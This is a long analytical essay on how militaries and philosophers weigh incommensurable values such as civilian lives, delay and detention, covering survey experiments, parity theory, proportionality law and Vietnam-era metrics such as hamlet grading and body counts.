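Studies of how people respond to large numbers of deaths give critics of human judgment better evidence about values. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997) asked people how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer rose from 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk to 100,000 when 290,000 were. The implied price of a life fell from about $1,100 to $100 only because more people were in danger.

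The participants seem to have judged the lives saved partly as a share of those at risk. A staff makes much the same mistake when it sets the scale for lives to fit the worst plan it is considering. A computer or a careful officer working by hand would avoid this by using a fixed scale.

Surveys about war suggest that people respond to the number of deaths, but not in proportion to it. In four experiments with representative samples in the United States and Britain, Johns and Davies told participants about civilian casualties from Western military action. Higher death tolls always reduced support for using force, but only moderately.

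### Trading civilians for soldiers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans a mock news story about a war (*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, 2017). In the story, as The National Interest recounts it, the United States imposes sanctions on Iran for violating a nuclear agreement, and Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, killing 2,403 military personnel. The United States can fight on towards Tehran, losing another 20,000 soldiers, or bomb an Iranian city to end the war.

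According to The Journalist's Resource, the sample was 780 adults and the bombing came in three versions: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and a conventional strike that would kill 100,000. In *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, Sagan and Valentino report that 56 per cent preferred the nuclear strike to the ground war when it would kill 100,000 civilians, and 67 per cent preferred the conventional strike. When the nuclear strike would kill two million, those who preferred it were no longer a majority, but about 59 per cent said they would approve of it, roughly the same as for 100,000. Sagan told The Harvard Crimson (2017) that the lack of a drop in approval was politically very significant.

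The strikes kill 5 civilians for each soldier saved in the smaller versions and 100 in the largest. If approval stays flat across that range, people may be ignoring the numbers. Alternatively, most of those who approved may consistently give their own troops' lives such extreme weight that they would accept almost any number of enemy deaths to save them. The fall in preference at two million suggests that the number mattered to some people.

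The answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. OpenGlobalRights' *Americans to Trump* reports a repeat of the experiment with 2,500 Americans. Support for targeting civilians was much lower among people who had read ethical and legal arguments, and views looked more nuanced when people didn't have to choose between two bad options. A program trained on the original answers would therefore learn a weight that partly reflects the questionnaire.

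In *Inconstant Care* (2022), Dill, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans, Britons and Israelis how they would balance protecting their own forces against avoiding foreign civilian deaths. Israelis were significantly more likely to put their own forces first, a preference associated with stronger nationalism and a belief that soldiers had not consented to risk their lives.

Officers know more about war than the public does, but they don't agree on the weights either. In *Unreliable Protection*, De Wijze, Statman and colleagues (2020) asked how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in two wartime scenarios. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that the participants were 289 academic experts from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. Unlike the citizens, the experts and officers were good at adjusting their answers to relevant facts, but they did not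 agree on a number. Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did, even though Israeli citizens in the other study were the most eager to protect their own troops. The questions differed between the two studies, so the results may be compatible, but a developer looking for "Israeli values" would get different answers from each.

People in the same army also weigh these priorities differently depending on their politics. Bell, Gift and Monten (2022), in *The moral foundations of restraint*, surveyed American officer cadets in 12 training battalions. Cadets who leaned Democratic generally gave more weight to protecting civilians, relative to military advantage and the safety of their own forces, than cadets who leaned Republican. Training did not fully remove the gap.

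### What the inconsistency proves

These findings describe three different problems. A person may answer the same question differently from one day to the next, make the same mistake every time, or simply disagree with other people.

Machines help most by reducing day-to-day variation in people's judgments. Dawes's formulas, fitted to people's predictions, predicted more accurately than the people did, mainly because a formula doesn't get tired or distracted. A similar formula fitted to a commander's choices could hold her to a rate of 55 minutes per death at three in the morning as well as at noon. James Black of RAND Europe reminded the Lords committee that people on a battlefield become exhausted, angry and traumatised, so this consistency could save lives. But a commander who departs from her usual rate may have a good reason, such as a rumour of a ceasefire, and nobody can tell from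 later outcomes which departures were errors. In *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, Bohrer notes that the law of war deliberately leaves commanders this discretion instead of requiring consistency.

A formula fitted to someone's choices also copies their consistent mistakes. If a commander gives 100,000 deaths nearly the same weight as two million, the formula will too. Developers could correct this by counting every life equally, but someone has to choose that moral principle. Many officers would reject it because they believe they owe more to their own soldiers than to strangers.

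When people disagree, there may be no error to correct. Developers could average the officers' answers, but they would first have to decide whether to include Americans, Israelis or the civilians who would be bombed. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and their colleagues could not find the number that converts military value into permitted civilian deaths, and Sulitzeanu-Kenan said that nobody can say what it should be. A later article on the study, *In Bello Proportionality*, proposes approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which focuses more on a commander's character than on a number.

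Gerras and Hill argue that machines can learn from mistakes that would kill a human commander. This is plausible for tactics, where a lost battle clearly shows that something went wrong. But machines, like human experts, lack such feedback when they weigh values. Language models do weigh values in their own way in war scenarios, but human inconsistency is not evidence that the models weigh them better.

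The evidence supports letting machines do more to apply weights than people now allow, but gives little support to letting them choose the weights. Software could, for example, show a commander that she valued a death at 55 minutes last week and at 14 hours today, and prompt her to say whether she meant to. This would expose her inconsistency without assuming either figure is right.

### Whether there is time to weigh

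A side that pauses to weigh its options may lose to one that does not, however good its values are. This argument from competition holds even if machines' judgment is no better than people's. Dear compares the situation to financial trading, where a one-millisecond delay is said to cost more than $100 million a year. Markets use short automatic delays, known as speed bumps, to contain errors. A regulator can impose the same delay on every trader, but Dear told the Lords committee that nobody can do that in war. Hill and Gerras add that delays compound, because each late decision leaves the next one more out of date.

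This argument is convincing for a ship under missile attack, where a crew may have only seconds. It is much weaker for comparing whole plans, because the comparison can take hours and the operations can last days. Speed is also one of the values being compared, so a planner should weigh what a pause would gain against what it would lose. At the earlier rate of 55 minutes per death, a half-hour review is worthwhile if it is expected to save more than about 0.55 lives. If the delay would also let the enemy reinforce and kill two more soldiers, the review would have to save more than about 2.55 lives, which it would do in some battles but not others.

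Acting fast can also add to the danger. Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, told the committee about a RAND war game with teams of people and machines on both sides. The fighting escalated quickly, because neither side knew how much the other had handed over to machines, and each had a reason to strike first. A single tabletop exercise proves little about how often this would happen, but it shows how greater speed could increase risk. In *Automating the OODA Loop in the Age of AI*, James Johnson goes further and argues that growing dependence on AI makes human involvement in command more important.

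An army can also avoid some of the delay by setting its trade-off rates before the fighting starts, as DeWees and colleagues propose, and letting software apply them at full speed. But it then can't reconsider the rates during the fight unless it builds in a pause. Dear called the choice of how much delay to accept "a profoundly difficult decision" and said it would have to change with circumstances. An army has to make that choice before the battle begins, because there may be no time afterwards.

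## The view that lives and liberties cannot be traded by formula

Anyone who fixes trade-off rates before the fighting assumes that such rates exist and that using them is acceptable. Many philosophers, lawyers and officers reject one or both assumptions. They often object with a phrase such as "you can't put a price on a life", which can express four different claims.

| Claim | Example | What follows if it is true |
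|---|---|---|
| Some values have no unit | No instrument measures morale the way a clock measures hours | Scores on that criterion rest on someone's judgment |
| Some pairs of values have no common unit | Hours of delay and nights in detention | No single trade-off rate is the correct one |
| Some values should not be traded at all | No gain in speed justifies torturing a prisoner | The value belongs in a limit, outside the sum |
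| A person must answer for the trade | An officer explains to a family why a plan cost their son's life | Even a correct formula cannot replace the officer |

Each claim needs its own evidence, and a person can accept one and reject the others. An officer could believe that one death is as bad as 55 minutes of delay and still insist that a human make the trade.

### Values without a unit

Some of the things that decide wars cannot be measured in any unit. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, lists esprit de corps, will, luck and chance. His article is about whether AI should help governments decide to use force, but military staffs face the same difficulty when they compare plans. He also points out that success has no universal scale. For Ukraine, it could mean retaking Crimea, recovering all the land Russia has seized since 2022, or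 surviving as an independent state. Software that gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success is useful only if someone has chosen which of these counts as success.

How much this matters depends on the kind of scale the formula requires. *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (Chang, 2013) distinguishes two kinds. A yardstick has a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. On a Fahrenheit thermometer, which has no true zero, 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, but people can still compare differences in temperature.

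The additive model needs only equal differences in a score to have equal value. A morale score of 0.8 doesn't have to mean twice as much morale as 0.4, but the step from 0.4 to 0.8 must be worth the same as the step from 0 to 0.4. A survey that sorts units into "low", "fair", "good" and "high" gives only an order, so an officer has to judge whether going from low to fair matters as much as going from good to high.

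The lack of a common unit is therefore a reason to record who set the scale, but a weak reason to give up scoring. Chang notes that even Aristotle, who denied that money measures all value, hinted that an agreed currency might be good enough for practical purposes.

### Two ways to relieve a town

The claim about pairs of values is harder to answer. The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek mathematics, where it described the side and diagonal of a square, because no unit fits a whole number of times into both. Yet the diagonal is longer than the side, which illustrates a warning from Chang, a philosopher at Oxford, that two things can lack a common unit and still be comparable.

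In an invented example, an army must get supplies to a cut-off town in territory it occupies. The fast plan takes 72 hours and detains 400 villagers along the road, most of them only because the soldiers have no time to question them. The slow plan takes 144 hours and detains 40. The plans are alike in every other way, including expected deaths. The commander has studied both and doesn't think either is better.

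Philosophers such as Joseph Raz and Derek Parfit test such cases by asking whether a small improvement to one option would make it the better one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Raz's example of a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to be. So the careers are not exactly equal either.

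Suppose the staff cuts the fast plan to 70 hours. If the two original plans were equal, the commander should now prefer the fast one. She will probably feel as torn as before, which would mean the original plans were not equal. Raz called such options incommensurable. Chang reserves that word for values without a common unit and uses "incomparable" for options that nobody can rank in any way.

A weighted sum cannot reproduce the commander's view. It gives each plan a total, so either one plan scores higher or the two tie. They tie only if avoiding one detention is worth exactly 12 minutes of delay (72 hours divided by 360 detentions). At that rate, making the fast plan two hours faster would put it ahead by the equivalent of ten detentions.

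Some philosophers reply that the commander just doesn't know enough. Wang (2025) disagrees in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, using the example of Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. Wang thinks the choice would have stayed hard even if the student had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how miserable his mother would be without him. Others, including the philosopher John Broome, attribute the difficulty to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after we count their hairs, and "better" may have borderline cases too.

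Chang (2002) offers a different explanation in *The possibility of parity*, arguing that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Her best-known case compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. If Mozart is comparable with the last sculptor, and one small step can't make a comparison impossible, then he is comparable with Michelangelo too.

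The same argument applies to the relief plans. A fast plan that detained 20,000 people would clearly be worse than the slow one. If we remove detainees one at a time until we are back to 400, no single removal could make the plans impossible to compare. The argument deserves some caution, because small steps that each look harmless can also lead to false conclusions, such as that a man with no hair isn't bald.

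### What a commander or a machine should do with a hard choice

Whether the plans are incomparable or on a par affects what the commander may do. Raz held that if neither option is worse, either choice is justified. In *Human in the Loop!*, a book chapter on AI, Chang argues that a person may flip a coin between options that are incomparable, uncertain or vague, but not between options on a par. When options are on a par, the chooser has to commit to one, and in Chang's view the commitment gives her a reason she didn't have before.

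Commitment to a plan can prevent losses from repeated switching. Suppose the commander adopts the fast plan, switches to the slow one, and then switches back after the fast plan has slipped to 76 hours. Each switch seemed reasonable because the plans were on a par, but she has lost four hours and gained nothing. Ranking the plans by a weighted sum with fixed weights would prevent this, which is an advantage of formulas. Broome's remedy is for her to keep to her earlier choice unless she openly disowns it.

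Chang wants engineers to build machines that recognise hard choices and call in a person to help with them. She doesn't object to machines making other choices, which she thinks is inevitable. In the New Statesman (2021), she argues that AI is designed as if values could be measured like lengths or weights, although there is no "meterstick of human values". In an interview with Cherwell, *Ruth Chang* (2026), she makes the same criticism of ethics, law and economics, which she says all rest on the assumption that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another.

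Wang agrees with Chang that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but criticises her for not saying which kind of AI she means. He looks at the two standard ways of pursuing several goals at once. One is a weighted sum, which always produces a ranking and so can't represent options that can't be ranked. The other discards only dominated options and lists the rest, but the list mixes hard choices with easy ones. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both stay on it, since each is better in some respect. So would the two plans from the Army's guide, where one uses a gallon less fuel and the other has 40 fewer casualties.

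Wang explores an ensemble as a possible solution. A simpler one is to give the program a range of trade-off rates. Suppose the commander is sure that avoiding a detention is worth at least 8 minutes of delay and at most 18, and finds every rate in between defensible. The program recommends a plan only if it is better at every rate in the range. The slow plan avoids 360 detentions, so the program recommends it if it takes less than 48 hours longer than the fast plan, and recommends the fast plan if the difference is more than 108 hours. Between those limits, the program makes no recommendation and leaves the choice to the commander. The difference here is 72 hours. Cutting the fast plan to 70 hours increases the difference to 74, so the program still makes no recommendation, as the small-improvement test requires.

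Philosophers disagree about whether numbers can represent parity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are on a par if it is reasonable to prefer either one, which fits a range of defensible rates quite well. In *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005), Chang argues, with a mathematical proof, that intervals of value cannot represent parity. A staff could use the range without settling this disagreement. The bigger practical weakness is that someone still has to choose the limits of 8 and 18, which are as sharp as a single rate would be.

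### The exchange rate implied by every choice

Decision analysts' standard reply to claims that values are incommensurable is that the commander still has to choose a plan, and her choice implies an exchange rate between those values. If she picks the slow plan, she accepts 72 hours of delay to avoid 360 detentions, so she must value avoiding each detention at no less than 12 minutes of delay. The analysts would rather she set that rate openly than imply it by accident.

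The best argument for this reply is that inconsistent rates are wasteful, even to someone who doesn't believe in a common unit. Suppose that a month later, at a second town, the same commander refuses to wait 30 hours to avoid another 360 detentions, which is 5 minutes per detention. Over both operations, she has accepted 72 hours of delay and avoided 360 detentions. If she had moved fast at the first town and waited at the second, she would have avoided just as many detentions with 42 fewer hours of delay.

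But inferring a rate from a choice assumes that people can rank every pair of options. Wang explains that economists make this assumption from the start when they work out people's values from their choices. If the commander can rank every pair, picking the slow plan shows that she ranks it at least as high as the fast one. But if the plans are on a par, she could reasonably have picked either, and her choice shows only which one she committed to.

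A choice can also imply a rate of exchange that was not the reason for it. In the self-driving cars Wang describes, the software adds up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and so on, and engineers adjust the weights until the car drives reliably in tests. The weights imply a rate for trading people's safety against the other terms, but no one claims that this rate reflects a defensible view of how to share out risk on the road.

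Similarly, the commander might choose the slow plan because she promised village elders that her soldiers would not hold anyone without questioning them. An analyst can calculate 12 minutes per detention from this decision, just as economists calculated a price per life from the Army's spending on tanks, but she didn't consider that number when she chose. A program that learned the 12 minutes and used it at the next town would not account for the promise, which might not apply there.

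The example of the two towns still gives a good reason to calculate the implied rates afterwards and ask the commander why they differ. She may have an explanation, for example that the second town was running out of water. If she has none, she has learned something about her own decisions.

### Values that people refuse to trade

Some people who would set a rate for trading detentions against speed would refuse to set one for torture. They can readily compare torture and speed, but they rank freedom from torture so far above speed that no gain in speed could make up for torture. Philosophers call this trumping, a word that the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin applied to rights. In a milder version, a duty outweighs ordinary benefits but gives way in an extreme case, such as when breaking it would prevent a nuclear holocaust.

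Anyone who holds that rights trump speed is ranking the two, so they can't also hold that the two are incomparable. Chang, in *Against Constitutive Incommensurability*, makes a similar point about people who refuse to give up a friend for money. Such people would usually give up money to keep a friend, which suggests that they think friendship is better, even though their refusal seems to show that the two can't be compared.

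The law of war contains several such limits. It bans torture and deliberate attacks on civilians, whatever the military gain. In occupied territory, the Fourth Geneva Convention allows an army to intern civilians only for "imperative reasons of security". Saving travel time is unlikely to qualify, so a lawyer would probably reject the fast relief plan before anyone calculated how many minutes each detention saved. The convention protects each villager separately, and getting food to the town sooner does not compensate the people detained. John Rawls called the general idea the separateness of persons.

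Absolute limits also have problems. Chang gives the example of an emergency doctor who could save more lives by working 20 hours a day instead of 16. If she spends some of those extra four hours on good meals, she hasn't misjudged the value of life. Armies also give medics leave, although someone might live if the medics stayed on duty.

Risk makes limits harder to apply, as the philosophers Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed in 2006. Almost any military action has some chance of killing a civilian, so a workable limit must specify the highest acceptable chance. Suppose a commander forbids any operation with more than a 1 per cent chance of killing a civilian. Two strikes with a 0.8 per cent chance each are acceptable separately. Together they carry a chance of about 1.6 per cent if the risks are independent, which exceeds the limit if the staff treats them as one operation. A program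 can check the limit only after someone decides what counts as one operation, and that decision affects how many civilians the army puts at risk.

Psychologists call values that people refuse to trade "protected values". In a 1997 paper, Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca found that people who hold such values tend to pay little attention to quantity, so destroying one species may seem as bad as destroying many. Baron and Sarah Leshner later found that many people softened their refusals when asked to think of counterexamples. A staff could ask a commander to think of counterexamples to her own limits before programming them into software.

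People also disapprove of those who even consider such a trade. In an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 2000, participants read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million on a liver transplant for a small boy or on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the boy. When he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him if he took a long time.

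An officer who writes down "12 minutes per detention" may face the same disapproval, even if her rate protects villagers better than a colleague's unstated one. This gives officers a reason to leave the number to a software default, so that they can't be blamed for considering the trade. Armies that want officers to state their rates would have to protect those who do.

### Someone who answers for the choice

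Some critics value the act of deliberating as well as the result, so even a perfect set of trade-off rates would not satisfy them. Renic wants decision-makers to have a "tragic sensibility", meaning that they accept that foresight has limits, that uncertainty never goes away and that unchecked ambition is dangerous. He admits that people's record is dismal. Leaders have always overestimated their chances of winning, and in 2022 many experts expected Russia to defeat Ukraine quickly.

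Renic worries most that AI will lead people away from the right questions. When NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, its military victory was never in doubt, and he thinks software would have confirmed this. But Libya then collapsed politically, and slave markets appeared on its coast. He argues that what counts as a just peace, and what sacrifices it justifies, are moral and political questions with no technical answer. The example is fair, but people overlooked those questions in 2011 without AI, and a planning program could also prompt them to consider what happens after victory.

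Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, and Renic have argued that ethics in war must stay open-ended and deliberative. In Computer Weekly's *Military AI caught in tension between speed and control*, Schwarz says that people are more likely to trust a machine's decision when they have less time to overrule it and can't form a full mental picture. On this view, deliberation involves more than calculation, because people discover what matters to them as they consider a case. The commander with the two relief plans might realise that the number of detentions troubles her less than soldiers taking parents away from young children.

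The U.S. Army sets criteria for comparing plans before any plan exists. This makes it harder for officers to use what they learn later, because a table with fixed criteria has no row for a new consideration. A sensible compromise would let the commander add a criterion late if she records why.

Deliberation also changes what happens after the decision. A total of 0.60 that combines deaths and hours does not show that anyone lost anything. A person who made the choice can regret the deaths even if she was right, and can visit the families or pay compensation. Renic therefore wants governments to leave time in their decision procedures for people to weigh political, legal and moral considerations.

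Relying on machines may also make people worse at this kind of thinking. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army Command and General Staff College, base their argument on Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and act well on it. Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts. Ringquist and Thompson infer that officers who repeatedly accept recommendations without seeing the reasons for them also form a habit, and will gradually lose the ability to judge. They call this moral deskilling, and think it can happen even if the AI makes decisions more accurate and less biased.

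They don't want officers to reject AI. They say prudence is also a virtue, and someone who routinely ignores tools that could improve decisions lacks it. Commanders remain responsible whether or not they use AI. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, share the worry about deskilling and recommend using AI only to generate options. They expect officers who stop making decisions to become less confident about challenging the machine and less prepared for when it isn't available.

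This argument is plausible but largely untested. Ringquist and Thompson use Israel's targeting in Gaza to show how much AI can speed up decisions, but decline to judge whether the officers involved lost any moral skill. A test would need some agreed measure of practical wisdom. Explicit numbers may also help. A commander who has to defend a 12-minute rate to her staff may think harder about detention than one who relies on instinct.

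### How the law compares civilian deaths with military gain

Military lawyers compare unlike values whenever a planned attack may kill civilians. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets out the rule of proportionality. It prohibits an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian deaths, injuries to civilians, damage to civilian objects or a combination of these, if the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

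The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that lawyers judge a commander by what she could foresee, whatever happened afterwards. "Concrete and direct" excludes vague hopes of weakening the enemy. The treaty gives no unit for measuring either side of the comparison and no figure for "excessive". This rule also covers only part of a staff's table, because detention comes under other rules and speed counts only as far as it brings a military advantage.

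A related rule in Article 57 does not require a rate. If a commander can gain a similar military advantage by attacking any of several targets, she must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A computer could easily apply this rule once someone had decided which advantages were similar.

When the things being weighed differ in kind, lawyers rely on an imagined reasonable person. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It noted that proportionality often involves comparing unlike quantities and values, and that a human rights lawyer and an experienced commander would probably weigh them differently. It left the relative values to the "reasonable military commander", and expected such commanders to disagree in close cases but agree in many others.

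The tribunal's judges used a similar standard in 2003, when they convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. They asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, took a similar view in its 1987 commentary on the treaty. It accepted that the weighing is partly subjective and called it a matter of "common sense and good faith" for commanders. The commentary also states that incidental civilian losses should never be extensive, which would limit them regardless of the military advantage. Many military lawyers reject that reading because the treaty prohibits only excessive harm, and heavy losses may not be excessive if the advantage is great enough.

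In 2011, the tribunal convicted the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, partly because many shells had landed more than 200 metres from any military target it had identified. The judges treated this distance as the limit of normal artillery error. The appeals judges overturned the conviction in 2012 and agreed unanimously that the trial judges had not justified the figure. They also criticised a finding that shelling one apartment building was disproportionate, because the trial judges had not concretely assessed the military advantage. The appeals judges did not rule out numbers altogether, but they found the justification inadequate even though the limit concerned artillery accuracy, which can be measured, rather than the value of lives.

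### Whether software could compute reasonableness

Dear's proposal to test machines on proportionality would need cases with agreed answers. Under the reasonable-commander standard, extreme cases could supply some, since commanders should agree on them.

Researchers could, for example, show 100 experienced commanders from several countries many realistic cases and train a program to predict their answers. If the program predicted that 97 of them would call an attack excessive, it could warn the commander and require her to consult a lawyer. If it predicted that 55 would, she would learn that the case was close. The range of trade-off rates for the relief plans works similarly, since the computer handles clear cases and returns the rest to a person.

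The survey of officers and experts described earlier found no agreed number of acceptable civilian deaths, which suggests that many cases would be close. A program could report that disagreement accurately, but a majority of 55 could still be wrong.

A more basic problem is that usual conduct can be unreasonable. In 1932 an American court ruled on tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the owners argued that few tugboats carried them. Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to take a precaution, and that courts must decide what is required. Similarly, if most of the 100 commanders came from armies that had grown careless about civilians, the program would treat carelessness as reasonable, so someone outside the program would have to be able to correct it.

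If a program can reliably estimate how many people are in a building, a commander who doesn't use it may no longer be making reasonable use of the available information. The legal standard could therefore require her to use AI for the prediction but still leave the comparison to her.

The International Criminal Court's statute makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the civilian harm would be "clearly excessive" compared with the military gain. A footnote to the court's definition of the crime requires the accused to have made that value judgment personally. A commander who approved a program's ranking without comparing the harm with the gain may never have made that judgment, so the court might be unable to convict her, however many civilians died.

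## What happened when values were turned into numbers in past wars

Critics of formulas warn that once a staff has a number, people stop making the judgment behind it. Past wars provide some evidence. American forces graded villages and counted enemy dead in Vietnam, and later set limits on expected civilian deaths in Iraq, Afghanistan and Syria. Israel reportedly set such limits in Gaza, where software also helped to find targets. People chose all of these numbers, so these wars are better evidence about fixed numbers than about numbers that machines choose.

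### Grading hamlets in Vietnam

In 1967 the United States had two main policies in South Vietnam, attrition and pacification. Attrition meant killing communist troops faster than the enemy could replace them, and pacification meant bringing the countryside under the South Vietnamese government's control. *U.S. progress reports for the Vietnam War, 1967-1968* (Travis, 1990) describes the reporting systems that American leaders created to measure progress on both. These leaders tracked attrition through estimates of enemy strength, and pacification through the Hamlet Evaluation System, a computer database that was already highly controversial at the time, according to *Computing Counterinsurgency* (Feichtinger, 2022).

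Every month, the American officer who advised a district graded each hamlet, or small settlement, on a worksheet. The items included guerrilla attacks, the hamlet's defences, schools, clinics and the government's response to what villagers wanted. Grades ran from A, for a fully pacified hamlet, to E. Advisers marked the worst hamlets "VC", for the Viet Cong guerrillas, instead of grading them. Staff in Saigon then compiled the results by computer.

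The Army soon paid a contractor to test the grades. Pool, Fowler and colleagues interviewed advisers in 40 districts for *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968). In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University questioned 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials, and the researchers turned the answers into grades on the advisers' scale. Analysts on the team also gave their own grades based on the same interviews. The table shows how each set of grades correlated with the advisers' grades.

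| Item | Villagers | Hamlet chiefs | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viet Cong military incidents | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Education | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| Share of refugees | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Government management | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Government response to popular aspirations | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Misconduct by friendly forces | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |

The advisers' overall grades for hamlets had a correlation of 0.35 with the chiefs' grades and only 0.07 with the villagers'. About 69 per cent of the advisers' grades came within one letter of the villagers', but Pool and colleagues calculated that chance alone would have produced 67 per cent. The rest were mostly too optimistic by the villagers' standard, with 29 per cent of all grades more than a letter higher and 2 per cent more than a letter lower.

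Pool and colleagues still judged the system basically sound for following security trends in a district or the whole country, though not for assessing individual items in a single hamlet. They reasonably argued that the villagers' grades were unreliable too, which lowers any correlation, and that a steady bias towards optimism would not distort a trend. But the interviewers could not safely enter hamlets marked E or VC, so nobody tested the grades where the government was weakest.

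### Proxies for loyalty and liberty

The advisers' grades matched villagers' reports best on things that people could see or count, such as attacks, classrooms and refugees. They matched much worse on loyalty, which pacification was supposed to win. The worksheet used proxies for loyalty, such as how well officials responded to popular aspirations. On that item, the grades had almost no relation to what villagers reported. One likely reason is that 30 of the 40 advisers named the district chief as a source, and he was an official of the government they were grading.

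The worksheet measured liberty even less well. The closest items in the comparison were misconduct by friendly forces and the harm their operations did to relations with villagers. The advisers' grades for misconduct were unrelated to anyone else's. Pool and colleagues left both items out of a hamlet's average because the worksheet listed them separately as "problem areas". A hamlet could therefore keep a B while soldiers mistreated its residents. A harsh curfew that kept guerrillas out could raise the security grades without lowering any item that measured liberty.

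Averaging also concealed trade-offs. Pool and colleagues converted A to 5, B to 4 and so on down to 1 for E. A hamlet with good schools and clinics that guerrillas entered every night might get a D under three security headings and a B under three development headings. Its average would be 3, a C. A well-guarded hamlet with no school or clinic could also average 3. A commander who saw only the C couldn't tell which problem the hamlet had. The average also made one grade of schooling worth one grade of safety, which few villagers would have chosen.

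In a 1970 version of the system, advisers answered questions about each hamlet. ctrlall's *Hamlet Evaluation System (HES)*, a web page that catalogues the software, lists a program called "Bayesian Score", which apparently combined the answers by formula. If so, much of the weighting had moved from an officer in the district to a program in Saigon. This is the closest a machine came to applying weights in any of these wars, though people wrote the formula.

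### How measurement changed behaviour

Pool and colleagues looked for signs that advisers inflated their grades to please superiors and found none. Only one of the 40 said that his superior's likely reaction affected his ratings. But in 1967 most senior staff used the grades for little more than briefings, so advisers had little to gain from inflating them. Pool and colleagues warned that if commanders emphasised the system more, subordinates might think they were being asked to show progress.

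In November 1968 the American and South Vietnamese governments began a three-month campaign to raise about 1,000 contested hamlets to at least a C rating. A planner with that goal has a reason to choose hamlets already close to a C and to move the troops elsewhere once those hamlets reach it, even if another hamlet needs protection more.

The grades also changed for reasons unrelated to the hamlets. In June 1967, when a revision of the system took effect, 68 to 91 per cent of advisers changed at least one grade, depending on the region. In the following months the figure fell to between 17 and 55 per cent in all but one region. Pool and colleagues suggested that advisers mark a change with an asterisk if they had changed their minds about a hamlet that had stayed the same. Without the asterisk, a general in Saigon could mistake the effect of new instructions for a change in the war.

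Workload mattered too. Nine of the ten advisers who graded fewer than 40 hamlets broadly agreed with the analysts, compared with two of the five who graded 80 or more. The numbers are small, but they fit the simple explanation that one officer cannot visit all 80 hamlets.

Commanders gave far more attention to the body count, the number of enemy dead that units reported, because it measured attrition directly. The count also depended on judgment, though it looks more objective than a grade for popular aspirations. Soldiers had to decide which of the dead had been fighters, and their superiors judged them partly by the total. In Operation Speedy Express, which lasted from December 1968 to May 1969, the US 9th Infantry Division reported nearly 11,000 enemy dead in the Mekong Delta but captured fewer than 750 weapons, about one for every 15 bodies. Some fighters may have been unarmed or lost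 their weapons, but the Army's inspector general later estimated that there may have been 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

Counting a dead farmer as a guerrilla is worse than giving civilian lives a weight of zero. In a table that compares plans, his death should lower the score for lives, but if a unit misclassifies him, his death raises the score for the mission instead. Adjusting the weights can't correct this because the error is in the score, and putting more weight on the mission rewards the mistake more.

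### The American casualty cut-off value

In later wars, American commanders set a "casualty cut-off value", which Adams (2017), a military lawyer, describes as the largest number of civilian casualties a commander may risk in one strike on his own authority.

The staff reaches its figure through a procedure called collateral damage estimation. The staff checks whether the weapon could harm nearby civilians or civilian buildings, and looks for a smaller bomb or a different fuse that would avoid the harm. If some risk remains, the staff estimates how many people will be present. Defense Daily lists urban density, the target's value and the type of surrounding buildings among the factors considered.

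An invented example shows roughly how the last step works. Suppose a building has 600 square metres of floor space, and buildings of this type hold about five people per 100 square metres at night and one by day. The staff would expect 30 people at night and six by day. If the bomb would kill half of them, the estimates are 15 deaths at night and three by day. With a cut-off value of 10, the local commander can approve the daytime strike himself but must send the night strike to a superior. If a family is holding a wedding there that afternoon, the daytime estimate will be far too low, because it relies on the average for the building type.

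A cut-off value for expected civilian deaths determines who can approve a strike, not whether it may go ahead, according to a former senior military lawyer quoted in BuzzFeed News' *This Is How The U.S. Decides How Many People It Can Kill*. If the value is 10, the procedure is the same for one expected death as for 10, and an eleventh changes only who decides. A cut-off value therefore differs from a weight, which would count each expected death against the strike. The law of proportionality applies below the cut-off as well as above it, so killing two civilians for a trivial gain can still be unlawful.

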